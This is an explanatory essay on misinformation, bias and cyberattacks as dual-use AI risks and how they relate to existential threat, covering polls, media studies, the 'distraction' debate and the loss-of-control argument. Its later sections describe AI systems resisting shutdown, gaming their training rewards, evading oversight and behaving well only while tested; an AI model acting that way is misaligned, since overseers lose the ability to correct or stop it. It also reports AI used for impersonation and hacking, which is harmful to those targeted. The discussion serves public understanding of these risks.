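# Misinformation, bias and cyberattacks as dual-use risks of AI, and their relation to existential threat

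## What dual use means and which harms people attach to AI

A technology is dual-use if the same capability can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Export-control officials use the phrase for goods with both civilian and military uses, and biologists use it for research that could produce either a treatment or a weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human judgement, is dual-use in an unusually broad way, because one general-purpose model can write, program, sort and advise. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, blocked a request for help with a proposal to enhance mutations in chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The company said such work could lead to better vaccines and also to a more dangerous virus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

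In public debate, people link AI to harms as different as false news, unfair hiring, hacking and human extinction, and the concept of dual use explains some of these much better than others.

The idea of dual use explains misinformation well, because AI's ability to write fluently can be used to help people or to deceive them. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it; when someone spreads it to deceive, it is disinformation. In interviews by the polling firm YouGov, one American woman mentioned using the chatbot ChatGPT to translate a confusing medical report. The people behind an influence operation focused on Iran used the same ability to impersonate a real activist. They fed Claude about 8,400 of his posts, had it imitate his style, and then posed as him in live conversations with his contacts, who appeared not to notice. Lee Li Ying described the case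 in the September 2026 Straits Times article *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

Finding software flaws is an even clearer example of dual use, because attackers and defenders do the same work until they decide what to do with a flaw. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model for approved security professionals. The model found unknown flaws in the engine of the Chrome browser, and Google repaired them. According to the Straits Times, a Chinese-speaking hacker group that used AI agents found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment within a month and targeted about 50 organisations around the world. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Using AI to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems is called cyber misuse.

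Bias differs from misinformation and cyberattacks in that nobody has to choose the harmful use. A program that scores job applications can pick out a talented person whom a hurried recruiter would have passed over. It can also mark down women, older applicants, or people from one district for no reason connected with the job. Bias is a systematic difference of this kind in how a system treats groups of people, which the purpose of the decision does not justify. The same recruiter, running the same program for the same honest purpose, may both find the talented applicant and exclude the group. An employer could set up a system to keep a group out deliberately, but most worry about bias concerns unintended harm, which a rule against bad intentions would not prevent.

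### Three categories of risk

Intention also separates the categories in the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. More than 100 AI experts wrote the report under Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations.

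Malicious use, or misuse, is when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. A malfunction is when an AI system causes harm by making an error or by acting against the intentions of its maker or user. Systemic risks are risks of harm to society from the wide use of AI that no single user or fault explains. The report's examples of systemic risks include falling demand for easily replaced work, such as translation, and a 6% drop in doctors' rate of detecting tumours in colonoscopies after they had worked with AI assistance for several months.

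Cyber misuse is malicious use by definition, and the authors classify it that way. They add that dual use makes it hard to police, because restricting the harmful uses can also slow the people who build defences. AI systems can weaken computer security through malfunction too. They sometimes write flawed code, and intruders can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as any other.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The report classes it as a malfunction, alongside chatbots that give misleading medical advice, because in both cases, despite the difference in scale, the system does something its makers and users did not want. To cause loss of control, systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut them down. In early 2026 the report described possible early signs of such behaviour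 in systems not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. Inside Privacy notes the report's caution that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

That summary has no separate heading for bias, so it has to be classified using the definitions. A hiring program that marks down a group against its maker's wishes has malfunctioned. If most large employers in a country use similar programs, the same people may be rejected everywhere, and the harm becomes societal even if each program's error is small. The report also finds that AI systems perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, which makes the service uneven even though no one designed it that way.

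Misinformation falls into all three categories. A propagandist who uses AI to write false articles is misusing it. A chatbot that invents a fact in reply to an honest question is malfunctioning. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated in June 2026, gives misleading information as its only example of a malfunction. Misinformation can also harm society when very many people read AI output, even if nobody intends to deceive them and there is no spectacular failure. The report warns that people rely on AI output even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 13% get news from chatbots. At that scale, small errors could together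 leave the public worse informed.

"AI misinformation" covers different problems that need different remedies. Closing a propagandist's account, for example, does not stop a model from generating false statements by accident.

### Catastrophic harm and existential threat

The philosophers who brought the word "existential" into this debate use it more narrowly than newspapers usually do. Nick Bostrom, in a 2002 paper on scenarios of human extinction, called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), described an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

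Both definitions depend on permanence, not the number of deaths. A plague that killed half the people in the world would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny would be existential if nobody could ever overthrow it, even if it killed few people. Bostrom described something like this second possibility for AI in 2003, when he wrote of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, pursuing a goal that seems desirable but turns out to be a "false utopia". Everyone might be alive in it, but things essential to human flourishing would be permanently lost.

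Catastrophic harm is less severe than existential harm. It occurs on a very large scale, but humanity can recover from it. Some writers set the threshold by deaths and others by money, so the term is vague unless they give a number.

Popular accounts often don't distinguish serious harms from existential threats. Lee, in the Straits Times, calls bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, mass disinformation and advanced weaponry "four existential threats", a list that omits bias. An attacker used AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records. An advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles, though few real users paid attention. Both cases are serious, but neither comes anywhere near a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and Lee does not explain how a larger one would. The label is therefore unproven,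 but it could still be correct, because a much bigger attack or a long accumulation of smaller ones might lead to such a loss.

Other journalists distinguish more carefully between catastrophic and existential harm. Ortutay and Chan, Associated Press reporters writing in the Los Angeles Times, describe a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. They add that attacks of this kind on power grids, water systems or banks might cost lives without ending humanity, which is catastrophic harm in the sense above. Some experts they consulted doubt that even this much harm could happen.

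### What the public fears

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults about the risks of AI's growth, putting some questions to only half of them, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the University of Pennsylvania's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) covers 1,099 adult citizens at the start of April. Two other polls covered extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one from late September, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses one of 3,008 registered voters in May and June.

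| Harm | What the pollsters asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% "high risk" | The Pulse of NH |
| Misinformation | AI's impact over the next 10 years on "the accuracy of news and information online" | 51% negative, 12% positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Bias | How much people trust AI to "make unbiased decisions" | 56% not much or not at all, 32% a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov |
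| Extinction | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Extinction | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |

The three rows on extinction show why such figures are hard to compare across polls. Depending on the wording, between about a quarter and about three quarters of Americans fear extinction. These results need not contradict each other, since a person can think an outcome unlikely and still be concerned about it.

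Comparisons within one poll are safer. In the Ipsos survey, hacking came well ahead of extinction, as did the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and rising economic inequality (54%). Annenberg respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact. But in an earlier wave of the same survey, 57% of 1,330 adults expected AI to be good for medical research, so the public already sees AI roughly as a dual-use technology.

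YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) measured concern about both misinformation and bias in a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March. Of these, 63% were very concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 26% about its effect on discrimination. The question covered technology in general, including social media, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on AI. Concern about discrimination varied widely by party, with 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans at least somewhat concerned.

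Despite the low figure for discrimination, many people lack confidence in AI's decisions. When YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at choosing job candidates, 50% thought it was worse and 12% thought it was better. For judging court cases, 57% thought it was worse and 10% better.

Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse worried more people, by 52% to 33%. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

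Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two top issues, and a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important. Researchers in Zurich have used news headlines to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern for nearer harms. A survey of 272 experts is more useful than opinion polls for judging whether any of these harms could grow large enough to cause extinction.

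### What the news covers

Most people first learn of these harms from the news. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 English-language articles on negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an AI model, to summarise each harm and sort it into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The researchers also labelled a sample of 300 harms by hand, and the model's sorting scored 0.90 against their labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

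The Repository has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These domains mix causes with subjects, unlike the three categories of the International AI Safety Report. The Repository puts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, together with cyberattacks, but has a separate domain for misinformation.

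The articles most often covered misuse and socioeconomic and environmental harms. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31.1% with misuse, compared with 20.2% for discrimination and toxicity and 19.5% for misinformation. (An article can count in several domains.) Misuse received more coverage than socioeconomic harm in Britain, India, Australia and Israel, but much less in South Africa. Because this scheme counts disinformation as misuse, the misinformation figure understates how much reporters wrote about false content.

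People disagree partly because they use the same words for different harms. Among American outlets, 36.1% of articles in right-leaning ones covered discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. Both groups would say they are worried about AI bias, but the right-leaning articles described chatbots skewed against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones described mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and police arresting a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match. On system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about safeguards that break easily.

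The sample is itself skewed, because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had located. Paywalls and dead links blocked access to the rest. The sample also stops in October 2024, before the AI-run break-ins and agent swarms that were widely reported in 2026, so the balance of coverage has probably changed since then.

Four views of how these harms relate have serious defenders. The first is that the harms AI already does to people should come first, and that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from them. The second is that loss of human control is the gravest danger, because people might then be unable to correct the failure. The third is that the choice between present harms and existential threat is a false one, because many smaller disruptions can weaken a society until a shock brings it down. The fourth is that AI is a normal technology,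 which spreads slowly enough for people to adapt, and that safety should come from resilience, a society's ability to absorb an attack or failure and recover from it.

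## The case for putting present harms first, and whether talk of extinction distracts from them

People who want present harms to come first point to cases that have already happened. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images of real people). They also list discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They call these harms "the real threat of artificial intelligence" and describe the idea that it could wipe out humanity as imaginary.

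When the police arrest the wrong person, a court can establish the mistake without relying on a forecast, researchers can count similar cases, and legislators can later check whether a new rule reduced them. Hanna and Bender want policy to rest on this kind of research. They distrust much of what AI companies publish about their own models because outsiders cannot test it. For example, OpenAI would not describe GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check its claim that the model solved problems that were not in that data.

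The people who suffer these harms usually have little power to object. Hanna and Bender mention the poor, Black and Indigenous families under heavier policing, and the low-paid workers who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not repeat it. But there is usually someone to hold responsible, such as the company that sold the face recognition software or the police force that bought it, whereas no court can hold a company liable for an extinction that has not occurred.

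Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, draw out what this means for business. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. If AI stays controllable, they argue, the risk of extinction costs companies nothing, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. Rules against discrimination, by contrast, cost money now. AlgorithmWatch's own work includes investigating discrimination by algorithms and checking whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation covered regional candidates in Germany. (They did not do so effectively.)

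Some critics also suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls such talk a diversion tactic by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Bender was still making the point in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her view that the companies are "saying 'look over here'" while environmental damage and exploitation of workers continue.

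*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead volunteer that their product might end civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers can handle the technology. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it.

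The argument returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined the calls for a slowdown.

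Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard does not try to settle whether the executives are sincere, which makes the argument harder to dismiss, since even a sincere warning can be convenient. But to show that the warnings caused distraction, Lennard would need evidence that the opposition weakened after them, and the article was written within days of the warnings, too soon to have that evidence.

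### A dispute about arithmetic

Loi and colleagues make a different complaint, saying that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to a common way of weighing them among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. The method multiplies the probability of an outcome by the number of people affected. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, which by this method outweighs any scheme to prevent wrongful arrests.

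AlgorithmWatch argues that this kind of calculation inevitably ranks present harms lower because it leaves out rights and dignity. It adds that the probabilities are less reliable than they look. We can observe how often a coin lands heads, but a survey about superintelligence collects personal judgements about something that has never happened.

These objections do not apply equally to everyone who fears extinction. TechCentral.ie reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of over 800 million lives. This calculation leaves out future generations, so the objection about trillions of unborn people does not apply to it. The objection about false precision still does, because the 10% figure is only Hubinger's judgement.

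Calling talk of extinction a distraction tends to obscure a disagreement about how likely extinction is. If Hubinger is roughly right about the risk, extinction deserves attention even if some of that attention is taken from work on bias. But attention to extinction is wasted if the true probability is negligible, even if it takes nothing away from other work. So the two sides could agree about where the attention came from and still disagree about whether that was bad.

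Someone can also put present harms first simply because money seems better spent on known harms with known remedies than on uncertain ones. This doesn't require accepting the further causal claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues used editorials, blogs and interviews to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of AI today. In their version, such talk has four effects, and if it has those effects, it is a distraction. The argument is valid, so they examined its premises, asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

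| Supposed effect of extinction talk | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and civil society | Unlikely; they already had power and money | It could |
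| AI companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Evidence points to other strategies | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians aim their bills at future AI | Evidence points the other way | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

The causal claim is the weakest part of the argument. Executives in tobacco and energy also dominated debates about their industries, but by playing down the risks, so powerful companies evidently don't need a story about extinction to be heard. Kayser-Bril's account of the European Union has the same weakness. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and some months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence doesn't show that the warning led to the push, because companies had a financial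 reason to want a weaker law whatever anyone said about extinction.

Later events have weakened one of the answers in the table. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steered debate towards future risks. They cited a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which looks more like suppressing talk of danger than encouraging it. After the executives' public warnings of September 2026, it is much easier to argue that companies do steer debate towards future risks. It is still unclear whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

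The remaining premise, linking the four effects to distraction, assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so one worry can grow only if another shrinks. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, since concern about one danger of a technology can make people more alert to its others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider a waste of time.

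Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He therefore has an interest in the question, as the AI companies do. Talk of extinction can suit some of those companies, as Gebru suggests, but dismissing it can suit others. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also argued that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculation.

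### What headlines do to people's concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

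One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

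The extinction headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
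| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, about three or four would pass that threshold by chance. The adjusted values therefore set a stricter standard.

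The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the figures for those risks would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. Most of these are too small to distinguish from zero, so the experiments also give little reason to think that extinction headlines increase concern about present harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate risks above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact.

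The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One would expect this if a biased hiring program seems less important right after a story about the end of humanity. But the effect did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement in a category instead of just one. The third experiment is the better evidence, but I would not dismiss the earlier result, because it is the only one that suggests distraction.

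Showing participants a few headlines cannot measure the effect of years of coverage. Even the control group had lived through a year of extinction stories before the first experiment began, so the comparison is between more exposure and slightly less. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, whereas a foundation with one budget, a student choosing a career or a committee with a few weeks of hearings has to set priorities. The distraction argument is mostly about such choices, which the experiments did not test.

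Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues did make people choose in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a survey of 1,063 Americans carried out in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations. The survey tested 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

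If talk of extinction moves the public so little, it is a poor way to distract them. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, with news of suicides linked to chatbots. But the six themes they tested did not include bias or misinformation, so the test does not show how either compares with extinction. It also predates the alarm of September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves campaigners who take extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly to build support for rules against catastrophic risks. That would use present harms to draw attention towards extinction policy, the reverse of what Gebru and Lennard fear.

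### Money and laws

Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to research on AI safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They also report that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction have money and political access, but it doesn't show what the money would otherwise have paid for or which subjects the senators neglected.

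Groups working on present harms did not lose their funding when extinction became a prominent concern. In August 2023, three months after AI executives and scientists signed a public statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That same month, Hanna's institute received $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years. These sums are tiny compared with $336 million, and they might have grown faster without the competition. But they rule out the crudest version of the argument, that money moves from one cause to the other.

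Lawmakers also continued to address present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

### Why Britain and the United States set bias aside

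Britain offers a better case for the distraction argument. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

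Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was dropping. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department would handle bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. The AI Security Institute would still study risks that come "from the models themselves", such as loss of control, but not bias, because ministers wanted it to concentrate on "the most serious risks". This is close to what people who fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms had predicted.

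Yet the announcement was mainly about crime, national security and economic growth. It mentioned an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services, and it came the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Fortune (2025) likened Kyle's words to the American administration's line against being too cautious about AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the announcement as a turn towards defence. All these explanations fit the evidence better than a sudden fear of extinction, though a habit of ranking harms by severity probably made bias easier to drop.

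In the United States, party politics explains more. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reported that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. NIST's web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the revision as still in progress.

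Businesses do not seem to have asked for an overhaul. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, a software industry group and seven other associations urged officials to keep the framework's core, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The journal did not report that they defended the passages on misinformation or diversity in particular.

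The administration dropped the word "safety" as well. It renamed the American AI Safety Institute in 2025, and in May 2026 NIST took the word out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. If officials had neglected bias because they feared extinction, we would expect them to keep and strengthen the safety bodies. Nor has the administration dropped bias entirely. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups in the renamed consortium, one of which covers the bias and limitations of generative tools.

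The timing is also evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk was prominent in 2023, when Sunak included bias in the British institute's remit and Biden included it in the executive order. By March 2026 people had largely stopped talking about the end of the world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Both governments made their cuts after the 2023 peak and before alarm rose again in September 2026.

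## The case that loss of human control is the gravest danger

The people who raised the alarm in September 2026 feared loss of control most, because humans can withdraw a biased hiring program or rebuild after a cyberattack only while they are still in charge. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that after an existential catastrophe nobody could learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

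### The argument in five steps

The argument usually runs like this:

1. AI systems will come to exceed people at most tasks, including AI research.
2. A highly capable system can have goals that do not match ours.
3. Most goals make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Training and testing may fail to reveal a mismatch before the system can act on it.
5. If people then lose control, they may never get it back.

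The claims about goals, resources and shutdown are conceptual. Philosophers reached them by reasoning about what pursuing a goal requires, before any such system existed. The claims about capability and testing are empirical, so researchers can check them as AI develops. The claim that loss of control would be permanent is partly conceptual and partly empirical, because it depends on what a superhuman system could do and how people could respond.

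Evidence for the claim about capability has grown quickly. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the latest, from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The latest answers are now two years old. By September 2026 people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That month Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described AI as advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

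In this argument, a system has a goal if it reliably picks actions that lead to some outcome and adapts when something gets in the way. It doesn't need feelings or malice. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, because skill at reaching outcomes doesn't determine which outcomes to pursue. A chess program that beats every human player still only tries to win at chess. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths, but it might not act on them, just as people often don't.

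The orthogonality thesis shows only that a mismatch is possible. How likely it is depends on training. Developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, so the resulting goals are not random.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. More computers and money would help a system cure a disease, and shutdown would stop it from finishing. The same is true if its task is to prove theorems or raise a company's profits, so it could resist shutdown even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thought a machine might wipe us out without caring about us either way, because most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". Bostrom adds that people are made of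 useful atoms.

But a limited task gives a system little reason to acquire power. A system asked to translate a letter by noon, for example, does not need a second data centre. The argument therefore depends on systems pursuing open-ended goals consistently, and Amodei has called it a "hidden assumption" that powerful AI would focus single-mindedly on one narrow goal. A contributor to *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replies that people who fear catastrophe have argued carefully for this conclusion. The dispute is about whether training produces one dominant goal or many conflicting habits, and only evidence from real systems can settle it.

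Developers train today's models by rewarding outputs that look right and adjusting the model to produce more of them, rather than by writing goals into it as code. A model can earn the reward by doing what the developers meant or by exploiting a gap between what they meant and what they measured. Grey and Segerie call the second specification gaming. They also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system that seems well-behaved in training shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. A system that could recognise a test would have reason to behave well during it whatever its goals were, so passing would be weak evidence of safety.

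In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is strongest against the treacherous turn, because a believer can dismiss any amount of good behaviour as concealment. Researchers can still test parts of the claim, such as by checking whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching.

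People who expect extinction are often vague about how it would happen. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that AI could design deadly viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and cause chaos just by talking to people. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the virus scenario. He told Scripps News that one misplaced step can ruin the result, and that if such work were easy, designing drugs would be too.

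This is a good reason to doubt one route to extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control, which could happen without a virus if AI systems kept the computers, money and infrastructure that people would need to regain control. People could also lose control gradually, though defenders of the normal-technology view dispute that people would fail to intervene in time.

### What the stakes add

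Even someone who finds the five steps unlikely may rank loss of control first because so many lives are at stake. The calculation that turned Hubinger's 10% estimate into an expected loss of over 800 million lives also works for much smaller chances. A 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction carries an expected loss of a million lives, so by this arithmetic anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that should worry about it more than about a disaster certain to kill a million people.

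The trouble with comparing risks by expected loss is that a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability. In a philosophers' example called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill a trillion trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. If you give his story even one chance in a trillion, the expected loss is a trillion lives, and you should apparently hand over the wallet. A government that reasoned this way would let whoever predicted the largest catastrophe set its priorities, however implausible the prediction.

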